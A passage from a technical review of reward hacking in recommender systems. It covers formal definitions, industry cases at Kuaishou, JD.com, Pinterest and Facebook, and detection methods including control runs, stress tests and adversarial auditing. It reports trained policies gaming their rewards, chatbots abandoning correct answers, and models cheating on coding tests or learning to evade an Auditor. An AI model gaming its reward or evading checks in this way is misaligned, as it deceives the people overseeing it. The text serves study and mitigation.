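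In the example, the old policy shows only items A and B, and across those items average clicks and average satisfaction are perfectly correlated. The policy that shows only C counts as hacking because it earns 0.050 satisfied clicks, below the old policy's 0.088. The new policy earns 0.108, so it does not count as hacking.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues. A policy that showed B 60% of the time and C 40% would earn 0.170 clicks and 0.092 satisfied clicks. Laidlaw and colleagues would not call that hacking, because 0.092 is above the old policy's 0.088. But a team that switched to this policy from always showing B would gain clicks and lose almost a quarter of its satisfied clicks. The old policy's value is the right threshold for deciding whether to replace that policy,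 but it is too low for judging whether the reward is good.

Whether a policy counts as reward hacking also depends on what the old policy showed. If the old policy had shown A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%, the correlation between clicks and satisfaction would be exactly zero, so clicks would not qualify as a proxy. Showing only C would be just as bad for users, but it would count as the result of a badly chosen reward rather than hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues want some exclusion of this kind because a system trained to minimise the true reward would also do badly, and nobody would call that hacking.

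The definition was tested in five simulated settings, none of them a recommender. In one, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic, and the proxy is average speed. Under the base policy, which is ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. The trained cars blocked the slip roads, so motorway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. By the true measure, total commuting time, the result was about 25 times as bad as ordinary driving. In all five settings, the proxy was correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but the policy trained on the proxy did worse than the base policy on the true reward.

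They also prove a limit on how much damage a policy can do if it stays close to the base policy:

(gain in true reward)/σ ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy)/σ′ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

where r is the correlation, σ and σ′ are the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy under the base policy, and χ² is the average squared importance weight minus 1. If the right-hand side is above zero, the true reward must have improved.

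Suppose the old policy shows A 78% of the time, B 20% and C 2%, which gives a correlation of 0.63. For the new policy, which shows A 30% of the time and B 70%, the bracket is 0.975 − 0.969, so the formula barely guarantees an improvement. For the policy that shows only C, the bracket is 3.7 − 5.4, which is negative, so the formula does not guarantee an improvement. If the old policy never showed C, the formula would not apply to the C-only policy, which is the coverage problem again. A team also needs data on satisfaction to estimate the correlation r.

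### Prediction errors and deliberate trade-offs

In the item C example, the policy actually gets 0.200 clicks per showing. Estimation error is a different failure from reward hacking, in which the evaluator predicts 0.200 but the live system gets 0.110.

The two can overlap when a model supplies the reward, because training favours items that the model overrates. *OxygenREC-v2* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on JD.com's shopping recommender, calls this a form of reward hacking.

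A team can tell an inaccurate reward model from a poorly chosen reward by comparing predicted clicks with actual clicks, and actual clicks with satisfaction. If users click less than predicted, the reward model needs work. If they click as much as predicted but are not satisfied, even a perfect model of clicks would not help.

A team may also accept a loss knowingly. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender*, trained a policy at Pinterest to choose the weights in the formula that ranks advertisements. The formula balances expected revenue against the chance that a user clicks, stays on the advertiser's page for 30 seconds or buys something. They tried several rewards in live experiments, with these results for the affected traffic:

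| Reward | Revenue | Click rate | Long clicks | Conversions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue plus user value, weighted by campaign type | −0.16% | +9.71% | +7.73% | +1.26% |
| Revenue only | +0.23% | −0.74% | −3.81% | −6.29% |
| Revenue plus the same click bonuses for all campaigns | −1.29% | +11.0% | +11.4% | −1.05% |

Yang and colleagues describe the revenue-only result as an inherent trade-off between revenue and user satisfaction. The policy did what its designers asked if Pinterest wanted only immediate revenue, but the reward failed to serve its goal if Pinterest wanted satisfied users. The fall in conversions could also reduce later revenue, since advertisers who make fewer sales may eventually spend less. The revenue gain is itself uncertain, because the table has no margins of error and the 0.16% fall in the main experiment was not statistically significant.

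A team can more clearly distinguish reward hacking from an acceptable trade-off if it decides in advance how many satisfied clicks it would give up for an extra click, because a team that decides after seeing the results can call any loss a trade-off. Moving from the old policy to only C gains 0.090 clicks and loses 0.038 satisfied clicks, so it makes sense only if an extra click is worth more than 0.42 of a satisfied one. Moving from the new policy to only C raises that threshold to 0.89. A service that advertisers pay by the click might honestly value clicks enough to accept one of these exchanges.

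### When creators respond to the reward

Suppose C does not exist at launch, so no test before launch can include it. The policy always shows the item with the highest click rate, so it shows B and earns 0.120 satisfied clicks per showing. A creator then notices that clicks bring an audience and makes C. Under the same rule, the policy now shows C, and satisfied clicks fall to 0.050 per showing.

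Facebook's experience shows that this can happen without reinforcement learning. In 2018 the company changed its news feed to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions", using weights that staff set by hand. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Wall Street Journal, 2021) reported from internal documents that a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30. Significant comments earned the same points whether the people writing them were chatting or quarrelling.

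Facebook's stated goal was to strengthen relationships and improve well-being. According to the newspaper, Facebook's researchers found that the change had unhealthy side effects on political and news content, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company they had begun posting more negative material because of the new ranking. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had an integrity team to identify and limit such problems.

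The Washington Post (2021), in *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'*, reported that Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in 2020 and that users' activity did not fall. That suggests the weight had added little to engagement. The parties' accounts are evidence that publishers responded to the formula, but they do not measure how much of the anger on Facebook it caused.

Researchers differ on whether to call this reward hacking. One of the introductory examples Skalse and colleagues give is universities that reject their best applicants to look more selective and so improve their ratings. Here those being rated exploit the measure, which supports a broad use of the term. But their formal definition compares policies in a fixed environment, and a creator who adds C changes the environment. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, put manipulation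 by other parties in a separate, "adversarial" category.

The narrower use is more helpful to a team deciding what to fix. Limiting how far a policy can move from the old one may stop the policy from finding C, but it will not stop creators from making more items like C as long as clicks bring them an audience.

### When the policy changes what users want

A recommender can also raise its reward by changing its users. Suppose people who see C for a month come to enjoy it, and the share of showings that satisfy them rises from 5% to 15%. The policy has made the service worse by their original tastes, but C is now better than B by their new ones. Both formal definitions use a single, fixed true reward, so neither specifies which tastes should count.

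In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) simulated a recommender of political content. A simple reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to polarise the simulated users with early recommendations, because polarised users responded more reliably to later ones. Evans and Kasirzadeh distinguish this from reward tampering, in which a system corrupts the process that produces its reward signal, for example by interfering with a sensor.

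Skalse and colleagues treat reward tampering as a special case of reward hacking and argue that a reward could in principle prohibit it, as long as the description of the environment includes the effects of tampering. To apply this to preference change, a designer would have to include users' tastes in the description and specify which changes are acceptable. Few people would object to a music service that introduced a listener to jazz. Whether a change in taste counts as hacking therefore depends on the goal, and a goal such as "satisfied users" is too vague to settle the question.

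The incentive to change users' tastes also depends on how much weight training gives to later rewards. Pinterest's policy is trained only on immediate rewards, so training does not favour giving up reward now to make users more responsive later, although the policy could still change their tastes by accident. In the Yambda-5B study, rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a reward 50 tracks ahead counts for only 0.5% of its value. But frequent retraining on users' latest behaviour could reinforce a change in taste that no single policy was trained to produce.

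### Kuaishou's OneRec

The *OneRec Technical Report* describes several problems that look like reward hacking but have different causes. Kuaishou suspected "slight reward hacking" in an experiment where the reward was a model's prediction that the user would view a video. Engineers compared training on candidate videos from the model as it was before reinforcement learning with training on candidates from the current model as it improved, known as on-policy training. On-policy training raised the predicted viewing rate by 5.61%, from 0.2262 to 0.2389. Watch time rose by 0.79%, and time in the app rose by 0.04%, which is below the 0.1% that Kuaishou treats as significant.

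The gap between 5.61% and 0.04% proves little by itself, because predicted viewing rate and time in the app are different quantities. Kuaishou's other experiments with the same reward provide a comparison.

| Change to training | Predicted viewing rate | Time in app | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding reinforcement learning | +6.61% | +0.38% | −2.65% |
| Scoring 512 candidates per user instead of 128 | +2.04% | +0.33% | −0.51% |
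| Searching systematically for candidates instead of sampling them | +1.45% | +0.60% | +0.36% |
| On-policy training | +5.61% | +0.04% | −0.44% |

On-policy training raised the reward far more than either of the two changes above it in the table, yet did much less for time in the app. This makes Kuaishou's suspicion reasonable. Still, time in the app did not fall, so the result would not count as hacking under the definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. Users may also have had little more time to give. (The original table lists the last change in videos viewed as −13.89%, but that figure repeats the comparison with Kuaishou's older recommender. The two versions' own results imply −0.44%.)

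Compared with that older recommender, these versions of OneRec reduced the number of videos viewed by about 13% to 15%, while watch time rose by 4% to 6%. Most of the drop in views came from changes other than the reward, since OneRec without reinforcement learning reduced views by 12.75% and adding reinforcement learning reduced them by only a further 2.65%. When the live system generated 512 candidates per request instead of 128, reinforcement learning increased views by 1.97%. Fewer views may also just mean that people watched longer videos or finished more of them.

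Kuaishou used the viewing rate mainly to compare training methods, not as a complete measure of quality. Training with the combined preference score instead raised watch time, time in the app and videos viewed by 0.17% to 0.26% in the main app, compared with OneRec without that reward. In Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app, the gains were 0.22% to 0.71%.

Another problem was that, after reinforcement learning, fewer than half of the video codes OneRec generated matched a real video. Each code has three parts with 8,192 options each, so there are about 550 billion possible codes, far more than there are videos. Kuaishou's explanation is that penalising poor candidates pushed most of the probability onto the code that was already most likely, leaving many valid codes no more likely than invalid ones. This looks like a side effect of the training method rather than reward hacking, since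 nothing suggests that invalid codes earned higher rewards.

The attempt to fix it did produce reward hacking. Engineers added a "format reward" for valid codes, calculated on five of the 128 candidates generated for each user. When they used the five most probable candidates, these soon became 100% valid, while validity across all 128 rose at first and then fell. The model had learned to produce valid codes only among the candidates that earned the reward. When engineers picked the five at random, overall validity reached 95%. Adding the format reward also raised time in the app by 0.13% and watch time by 0.30%. This is the clearest case of reward hacking in the OneRec work, because anyone can count valid codes without deciding what users want.

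Kuaishou reports that OneRec also showed significantly more videos from viral content farms when no filter followed the model. These farms mostly repackage other people's clips, with uneven quality, and Kuaishou worried about the effect on the wider community of creators. It corrected this by multiplying a farm video's reward by a factor below 1 whenever such videos exceeded a target share. Exposure to them fell by 9.59%, while watch time and time in the app stayed stable.

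Several of the earlier descriptions fit this case. The farms made videos that attract attention, the policy learned to favour those videos, and Kuaishou then chose how many to allow. The stable watch time suggests that the correction did users little harm. But engineers could apply it only because they already knew about the farms and had a way to label their videos.

### Real user feedback as the reward

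Kuaishou's next version based its reward on what users did instead of what a model predicted. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) states that this can avoid reward hacking, but later claims only that it reduces the risk. The weaker claim is sound, because a policy cannot exploit a reward model's errors if there is no reward model. But a policy can still hack a reward based on real behavior, as with item C, whose clicks were real.

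The new reward depends mostly on how long people watch. It compares the time a user spent on a video with the time they spent on earlier videos of similar length, so long videos have no automatic advantage. Videos in the top quarter of each training batch on this measure earn +1, those the user explicitly disliked earn −1, and the rest earn nothing. However, the reward would still favour a video that keeps people waiting for a disappointing ending, unless they press "dislike".

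Kuaishou first trained the policy on users' responses to the older system's recommendations, then added responses to OneRec's own. The table gives the changes in the main app relative to the first version of OneRec. The last column comes from a later experiment, which Kuaishou says used the same setup as the previous one.

| | Older system's recommendations only | With OneRec's own | Later experiment, with OneRec's own |
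|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.165% | +0.227% | +0.299% |
| Watch time | +1.054% | +0.648% | +0.610% |
| Videos viewed | −0.901% | +0.716% | +0.647% |
| Forwards | −2.162% | +3.426% | +0.803% |
| Comments | −4.982% | +6.392% | +0.944% |

In the first column, people watched for longer but commented about 5% less, and comments fell by a similar amount in Kuaishou Lite. This would be a success if Kuaishou's only goal were time in the app, but if the goal includes discussion between users, the reward worked against it despite the real feedback.

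The reward was the same in all three columns, so it cannot fully explain the drop in comments. A policy trained only on the older system's recommendations cannot learn from users' reactions to its own mistakes. Adding its own recommendations to the training data supplied that feedback, and comments recovered in both apps. The size of the recovery is uncertain, since the gain in the main app was 6.4% in one experiment and 0.9% in the next. The reward still gives no credit for comments, so another change to training could reduce them again.

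The later experiment also compared this user feedback reward with a reward model. Time in the app rose by 0.269% with the reward model and 0.299% with user feedback, a difference too small to matter by Kuaishou's standard. Comments rose by 15.5% with the reward model and 0.9% with user feedback, and the reward model also did better on likes, follows and forwards. These are real actions by users, so the results give no sign that the policy was exploiting the reward model at users' expense. Kuaishou's explanation is that the reward model combines many kinds of response, while the feedback reward depends mainly on watching. The range of responses the reward covered therefore seems to have mattered more than whether it came from a model.

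Tang and colleagues at JD.com also say that OneRec-V2's approach reduces the risk of reward hacking but does not remove it. Their own system rewards a recommendation for matching an item that the user went on to click or buy. This reward uses no separate model that could overrate an item, but it partly rewards imitating the existing system, because users could choose only from what that system showed them. The live evidence for this part of their method comes from one area of the site, where sales value rose 4.25%, just reaching statistical significance (p = 0.048). The conversion rate did not change significantly.

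OneRec-V2 also reduced views of newly uploaded videos, a problem that did not appear in its main results. In a separate test on 1% of traffic, where the new version handled every request, these views fell by 45% in the main app and 37% in Kuaishou Lite, while comments in the main app rose by 29% and time spent there by 0.4%. The new version also had a different architecture, so the test does not show whether the reward was responsible. But a reward based on how people respond to the videos they see does not measure how many new videos go unseen.

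## Tests that expose reward hacking before launch

Item C was easy to assess because the table gave the share of satisfied clicks. Real teams rarely have that data before launch, so they usually rely on a judge, a second model or metric that scores the new policy's recommendations.

### A judge that shares the reward's errors

A judge that makes the same mistakes as the training reward will approve a policy that exploits them. The argument has two premises.

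1. Training moves the policy towards items with high rewards, so the policy ends up showing too many of the items that the reward overrates.
2. The judge overrates those items too.

The judge's score then rises along with the reward, whether or not users benefit.

The first premise holds for almost any reward that contains errors. Tang and colleagues add that a ranking model scores unfamiliar outputs unreliably, and a policy in training keeps producing outputs unlike those in the log.

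Whether the second premise holds depends on how the team built the judge. If the judge and the reward both predict clicks, even a perfect judge will approve item C. If they predict different things but were trained on the same log, both may still have learned the same false pattern.

The more closely a judge's errors correlate with the simulator's, the more the judge will overrate the policy. In the earlier simulator example, every track had a true reward of 0.10, but a policy that picked the highest of 100 predictions appeared to earn 0.150. If a judge's errors are as large as the simulator's and have a correlation of ρ with them, the judge will score the chosen tracks at 0.10 + ρ × 0.05 on average. With a correlation of 0.5, that score is 0.125, a false gain of 25%. Averaging several such judges still gives 0.125 if they and the simulator all learned the same error from the same log.

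Using a different kind of model as the judge may not avoid this, because models of different kinds can share a fault. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, trained language-model recommenders on scores from four kinds of collaborative-filtering model, which predict a user's choices from those of other users. All four had learned from the same histories. In all 16 combinations of model, dataset and item coding, the trained recommender ranked fewer different items first.

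Experiments on language models suggest that using several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed. One chatbot did so 34% of the time before reinforcement learning, 68% after training on a single reward model, and 50% after training on the average of several. They argue that looking for disagreement between reward models fails when the models share the biases of their training data.

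The shared errors push a partly independent judge towards approval, so its approval is only weak evidence that a policy is sound, and its disapproval is more informative.

### Plotting the reward against a second measure

The simplest test is to plot the training reward and a second measure at regular points during training. Xu, Zhang and colleagues did this at JD.com over 2,500 training steps in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026). The reward was the click prediction of a production ranking model. The second measure was the hit rate, the share of test users whose actual next item was among the policy's top ten.

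| Training | Predicted clicks, top ten | Hit rate, top ten | Invalid items generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.198 | 11.01% | 0.08% |
| Reward only | 0.216 | 10.39% | 0.89% |
| Reward plus imitation of the log | 0.239 | 11.06% | 0.59% |

Training with the reward alone raised predicted clicks by 9%, but the hit rate fell and invalid items became eleven times as common. When the team trained on more data, the hit rate dropped sharply, so they kept to one week of logs.

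With imitation added, the hit rate stayed almost flat instead of falling, but the reward still rose by 21%. In a live test, this version produced no significant change in page views or time spent, so the hit rate was a better guide to the live result than the reward.

A falling hit rate, like a drop in any measure of agreement with the log, can also mean that the policy has found good items the old system missed. Invalid items are easier to interpret, because recommending an item that does not exist helps no one.

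A team should decide in advance how large a fall in hit rate will stop training. *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (2026) defines collapse as a top-ten hit rate more than 0.02 below its previous best on validation data. JD.com's final hit rate was only 0.006 below its starting level, so a margin of 0.02 could easily have missed the problem. The right margin depends on how high the hit rate is and how much it varies by chance.

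Software can also look for the divergence. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built six detectors. One raises an alarm when the correlation between the training reward and the true reward falls by more than 0.5. On 2,156 episodes from games, simulated robots and similar tasks, 78% of the alarms were correct, and the detectors caught 82% of the cases that experts had labelled as hacking. They also simulated a recommender, where clicks and satisfaction diverged by 34%.

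These results all come from simulations in which the true reward was available. The share of correct alarms also depends on how common hacking is. Experts found it in 21% of the episodes. If 2% of a team's candidate policies were hacking, only about one alarm in five would be correct at the same error rates.

### When a ranker's score can be trusted

Xu and colleagues also tested their reward model before relying on it. They had the recommender generate 50 candidates for each test user, then compared where the recommender and the ranker placed the item the user chose next. Averaged over all users, the ranker placed it only half a place higher than the recommender did. With 128 candidates, the ranker placed it slightly lower.

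In the 42% of cases where the recommender had placed the item outside its own top third, the ranker moved it up from position 30 to position 19 on average. The averages imply that the ranker moved the item down by about 7 places in the remaining cases.

Part of this contrast comes from how the cases were chosen. When the recommender has placed an item low, almost any other ordering will tend to place it higher. A random ordering would put it at about 25, which accounts for roughly 5 of the 11 places. The other 6 are evidence that the ranker uses information the recommender does not.

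A further check required the ranker to put the chosen item in its top third and candidates generated for other users in its bottom tenth. Only 11.6% of cases met both conditions, and in those the ranker moved the item up by 23 places. That rise is weak evidence for the ranker, because the check selects cases where it placed the item high. A random ordering that happened to put the item in the top third would move it up by about 22 places. The separation from other users' candidates is better evidence, since a random ordering would very rarely put all of them in the bottom tenth.

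Their method, AdaGRPO, uses the reward only in cases that pass both checks and imitates the log in the rest. Its final hit rate was 11.63%, with 0.27% invalid items, both better than for either version in the table. In a live test against the production system, it raised a measure of page views by 0.43%. However, results for five equal groups split by difficulty imply an average gain of only 0.05 percentage points over the version with imitation, compared with 0.57 in the main results. Xu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

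A team can run the same checks separately for new, rare and popular items to find where its reward model is weak. The checks need a known next item, so they cannot show whether the scores are reliable for items that the old system never showed.

### Judges trained on later data

*RecoReward* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that writes descriptions of live streams on Kuaishou. The recommender uses these descriptions to match streams with viewers. During training, a fixed matching model provided the reward by scoring how well a description suited a streamer's past viewers.

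They judged the writer with three new matching models instead of that model. To train them, they generated new descriptions of 69,947 streams with each version of the writer. The training data covered six days, and the test used what people did on the seventh. For the larger of the two writers, the share of test cases in which the right stream appeared among the top 128 rose from 6.25% to 8.66%.

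Training new judges removes errors specific to the old matching model. Testing them on the next day's behaviour checks the result against what users did instead of another predicted score. But all the data came from the same platform, so no judge could learn how viewers would respond to streams they never saw.

One comparison may show over-optimisation. When the writer produced 16 descriptions per stream during training instead of 12, the top-128 result improved from 7.73% to 7.90%, but the top-64 result fell from 4.61% to 4.56%. Mu and colleagues suggest that producing more candidates makes training more likely to find descriptions that the reward overrates. The evidence is weak because they trained each version of the writer only once. In their main results for a writer of the same size, the top-64 figure varied by 0.27 percentage points between judges, more than five times the fall.

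### Control runs

A control run repeats the training, changing only the reward. A random reward shows what the training method does by itself. A simple reward, such as one for generating the item the user chose next, shows whether a basic signal would have produced the same changes.

Control runs can also reveal that a reward had no effect. In *Exploring Forum Post Retrieval with Generative Modeling*, a 2026 paper on recommending forum posts, a reward aimed at the target metric produced the same model as one aimed elsewhere. The right post was so rarely among the sampled candidates that about 95% of the groups provided no training signal. A policy trained this way could pass every test for reward hacking because the reward had not changed it.

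### The collaborative-reward study

Li and colleagues ran controls, split the reward into parts, and measured which items the policy showed. They trained a small language model to recommend products from two public Amazon datasets, Beauty and Sports. The reward was the score that a fixed collaborative-filtering model gave each candidate.

They split that score into two parts:

score(user, item) = item average + remainder.

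The item average is the item's mean score over 4,000 sampled user histories. The remainder is how far a given user's score for the item is above or below that average. The researchers then trained separate recommenders on the full score, on each part alone, and on control rewards. The table gives the Beauty results for the version that represents each item as a short code based on its content.

| Training reward | Hit rate, top ten | Different items ranked first | Share of catalogue in any top ten |
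|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.0851 | 1,317 | 44% |
| Random numbers | 0.0849 | 1,313 | 44% |
| Simple rule based on the next item | 0.0876 | 1,659 | 54% |
| Full collaborative score | 0.0843 | 837 | 40% |
| Item average only | 0.0318 | 32 | 6% |
| Remainder only | 0.0813 | 1,830 | 58% |

A team that checked only the hit rate would have seen almost nothing wrong with the full score. The hit rate fell from 0.0851 to 0.0843, which was not statistically significant, but the number of different items in first place dropped by 36%. On Sports, that number dropped from 840 to 169, and the hit rate also fell, from 0.0473 to 0.0418. With two larger language models on Beauty, the hit rate rose while the number of different first-place items fell by 23% and 41%.

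Training with the random reward left the count within 21 items of the starting model's in all four combinations of dataset and item coding, so training alone did not cause the narrowing. The simple rule also avoided the collapse, but its runs sometimes used a different learning rate, so it was not a perfectly matched control.

Splitting the reward into the item average and the remainder locates the fault more precisely. When trained on the item average alone, the recommender chose only 32 different first items across 15,750 test users, compared with 1,830 when trained on the remainder. These runs show that the item average contributes to the narrowing, but they don't measure how much of it the average caused.

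Suppose the model scores a popular shampoo at 3 for everyone, and a less common soap at 1 for the average user and 2.5 for someone who likes it. For the person who likes the soap, subtracting the average user's scores leaves 1.5 for the soap and 0 for the shampoo. But the shampoo still has the higher full score, so training on full scores pushes the recommender towards the shampoo for both kinds of user.

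When Li and colleagues used the reward model to rank the Beauty catalogue directly, it put 3,407 different items in first place. Recommendations narrowed only after they trained another model on its scores, so inspecting the reward model's own recommendations would not have revealed the problem.

The overall hit rate also did not show losses among users whose next item was moderately popular, between the 20th and 80th percentiles. Their hit rate fell by 9% on Beauty with content-based codes and by 56% on Sports. It fell in every training run, including those that gave each item its own single code.

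The first correction subtracts each item's average from its reward and trains on the remainder. The second also divides the remainder by how much the item's score varies between users. For mid-popularity items on the Beauty dataset, the first correction raised the hit rate from 0.0315 to 0.0392, and the second raised it to 0.0401. Both are above the starting model's 0.0346.

On Beauty with content-based codes, subtracting the average lowered the overall hit rate by about 0.003 compared with the full score, or about three users in every thousand. The loss came mainly from users who went on to choose a popular item. In the other three combinations, the same correction gave a higher hit rate than the full score.

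Popularity is useful information, so removing all of it can go too far. On Beauty, subtracting half of the item average left 1,349 different items ranked first and a hit rate of 0.0850, almost exactly the starting model's figures. On Sports, the same subtraction left only 364 different items ranked first, less than half the starting number. A penalty ten times as strong for moving away from the starting model did not solve the problem, changing the count by at most about 23 items in any setting.

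The study is strong evidence that a faulty part of a reward can narrow the range of recommended items without changing accuracy much. It is weaker evidence about the effect on users, because all the tests were offline and a wider range is not always more satisfying. A team needs to decide whether variety is part of its goal before it calls this narrowing a case of reward hacking.

### A training fault that looks like hacking

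A training method can produce symptoms similar to those of reward hacking even when maximising the reward would do no harm. In *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, Chen and colleagues trained generative recommenders on five public datasets and recorded where each test user's next item ranked in the whole catalogue. Reinforcement learning generally improved the top of the list, but the next item was less often among the first few hundred.

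| Office products dataset | Next item in top 10 | Top 50 | Top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.97% | 25.73% | 52.84% |
| After | 16.41% | 24.22% | 47.69% |
| After, with the remedy below | 16.89% | 26.27% | 52.14% |

In the top 500, Office had the largest loss, at 5.1 percentage points, and the other four datasets lost 0.04 to 1.5 points. On all five, 14% to 22% of the next items that had been in the top 500 dropped out.

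These losses matter because many services use a generative recommender to generate candidates for a separate ranker. A Taobao system passes 1,500 candidates to its ranker, and a Pinterest system passes 100. The usual evaluation covers only the top ten, so it would show the improvement and miss the losses.

Chen and colleagues traced the loss to how training treats candidates the user did not choose. For each user, the recommender generates 16 candidates. If one of them is the item the user chose next, training makes it more likely and the other 15 less likely. But the log records only one next item, and many of the other candidates would also have been reasonable recommendations. Some are items that users with similar histories chose next.

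All users share one network, so penalizing an item for one user also lowers its score for similar users. If the item is the right answer for one of those users but is missing from that user's 16 candidates, the whole group gets zero reward and nothing raises the item's score again.

Several experiments support this explanation. Removing the penalties eliminated both the loss and the improvement at the top. Keeping only the penalties reduced the share of next items in the top 500 by 19 to 21 percentage points on the two datasets tested. Counting how often each item would receive penalties and rewards, before reinforcement learning began, also made it possible to predict which users would lose most.

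Chen and colleagues also proved that the reward objective itself is not to blame. Let p be the true probability that an item is the user's next choice, and let β set the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Perfect training would give each item a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(p/β).

Suppose β is 0.1 and two items start with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.05, while their true values of p are 0.02 and 0.05. Perfect training multiplies the starting probabilities by about 1.22 and 1.65, giving 0.073 and 0.082 before rescaling, so the second item overtakes the first. One item can overtake another only if its p is higher. Every item that enters the top 500 therefore has a higher p than every item that leaves, and the expected hit rate cannot fall at any depth.

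The loss therefore comes from training on one recorded choice, updating only the sampled candidates and spreading those updates across users, not from reward hacking.

The proposed remedy keeps the reward unchanged but, for each user, also samples 16 items outside the candidate group during training and penalises changes in their relative scores. This preserved the gains at the top of the ranking. On the Office dataset it also recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 points of recall lost in the top 500, and on the other datasets it restored recall to the starting model's level or slightly above.

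A team can test whether a fault comes from the reward or the training method by changing one at a time. In the collaborative-reward study, changing only the reward removed the narrowing. In the recall study, adding a term to the training method restored the lost items with the same reward. The distinction is not always clear, since a reward that recognised several acceptable items per user might also have prevented the recall loss.

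### Rating what the new policy promotes and demotes

Human raters can notice faults that every model trained on clicks would miss. But they are slow and expensive, and most of their work is wasted if the old and new policies agree on most recommendations. It is better to have raters judge only the items that one policy shows more often than the other.

*Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* describes how Google used this approach for Discover, its personalised feed of web articles. Users reported out-of-date articles too rarely for the reports to determine the result of a single experiment. Instead, each week for four weeks, the team sampled articles that received noticeably more or fewer views under the new version. Five people rated each article, and the team counted it as stale if at least three rated it stale.

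Of the articles the new version promoted, 4.3% were stale, compared with 11.2% of those it demoted, a difference of 6.9 ± 2.2 percentage points. A baseline that used simple age limits and removed articles with falling engagement made no detectable difference.

The new version was a filter for stale articles, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but the method applies to any change in what users see. Google took its samples from a live experiment, though a team could run the test before any live experiment by comparing the lists the two policies would produce for the same logged users.

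In the item C example, the new policy promotes C and demotes A and B. Suppose raters check 100 clicked showings of promoted items and 100 of demoted items, and agree with users about which were worthwhile. They would approve about 25% of the promoted clicks and 80% of the demoted ones, a gap of about nine standard errors. Detecting a small change in overall satisfaction from a random sample could take far more ratings.

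The percentages apply only to items whose exposure changed, so they do not measure how common the problem is across the service. Raters also answer only the question the team asks, and they do not know each user's history. A substantial share of the remaining complaints about stale articles on Discover were about things the user had already seen, which a rater looking at one article could not have known.

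### Stress tests and adversarial audits

A team can look for a reward's weaknesses before a policy finds them. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma change superficial features such as formatting separately from the content, then measure which changes affect the score. A score that responds strongly to changes in presentation alone is easy to exploit.

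They report a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes from 15 simulated environments. Shihab and colleagues reported the same figures earlier for their six detectors, so it is unclear how much the stress test contributes. The method was also tested on language models, but not on a live recommender.

*RubricRobustness*, a test for models that grade chatbot answers, damages answers that the grader has already scored. It reverses statements, deletes parts and adds irrelevant text. A reliable grader should lower its score each time.

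A team could test a recommender's reward by making only a video's title more sensational, then keeping the title and replacing the video with an unrelated one. If the score rises in the first test and stays the same in the second, the reward depends on the title and not the video. The reward model may still predict clicks accurately, but clicks would then be a poor reward. The check at JD.com that used candidates meant for other users is similar, because a ranker that scores them highly depends too little on who the user is.

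Stress tests find only the weaknesses their designers think to look for, but adversarial auditing automates the search. Beigi and colleagues train one language model, the Hacker, to earn high scores from a fixed reward model. A second model, the Auditor, learns to recognise the Hacker's exploits from the reward model's internal activity, while the Hacker learns to avoid detection. They then train the final chatbot with a lower reward for any answer the Auditor flags as suspicious.

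In the experiment on abandoning correct answers, this reduced the rate from 68% with ordinary training to 36%, close to the 34% before reinforcement learning. On coding tasks, it reduced cheating on the tests from 57% to 18%, though the rate had been only 4% before training. The Auditor needs to learn from examples of good answers, and Beigi and colleagues checked theirs against independent measures of quality. A recommender team would need a similar set of recommendations known to have satisfied users. The published results cover only language models.

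A simpler version of the test needs no Auditor. The team trains a disposable policy on the reward for much longer than usual, with no penalty for moving away from the old policy, and has people examine its recommendations. A policy trained this way on clicks would soon show little except item C, even if the version intended for launch still showed mostly B. The test covers only items that already exist, so it can't reveal the misleading videos that creators might make after launch.

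## Experiments and holdbacks when the groups affect each other

The fourth premise of the launch argument is that the result of a small randomised experiment still holds when every user has the new version.

### What randomisation settles

Suppose the service in the running example tests its two policies live, with 1,000 showings each. The standard error of the difference in click rates is about 0.015, no better than that of the paired estimate from 1,000 logged showings. But the live test is more trustworthy because it records whether users click item B when they see it, so the evaluator needs no propensities, importance weights or reward model. Random assignment also puts about the same proportion of keen users in each group, even if nobody knows who they are.

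The comparison still relies on the stable unit treatment value assumption, which requires that a user's response not depend on which version other users have, and that each version work the same way in the test as it would after launch. A fixed policy often comes close to meeting these conditions, but an algorithm that retrains during the test usually doesn't, because its training data include the behavior of users who had the other version.

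### Symbiosis bias

*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses "symbiosis bias" to mean the error that arises when the algorithms in a test train on each other's data.

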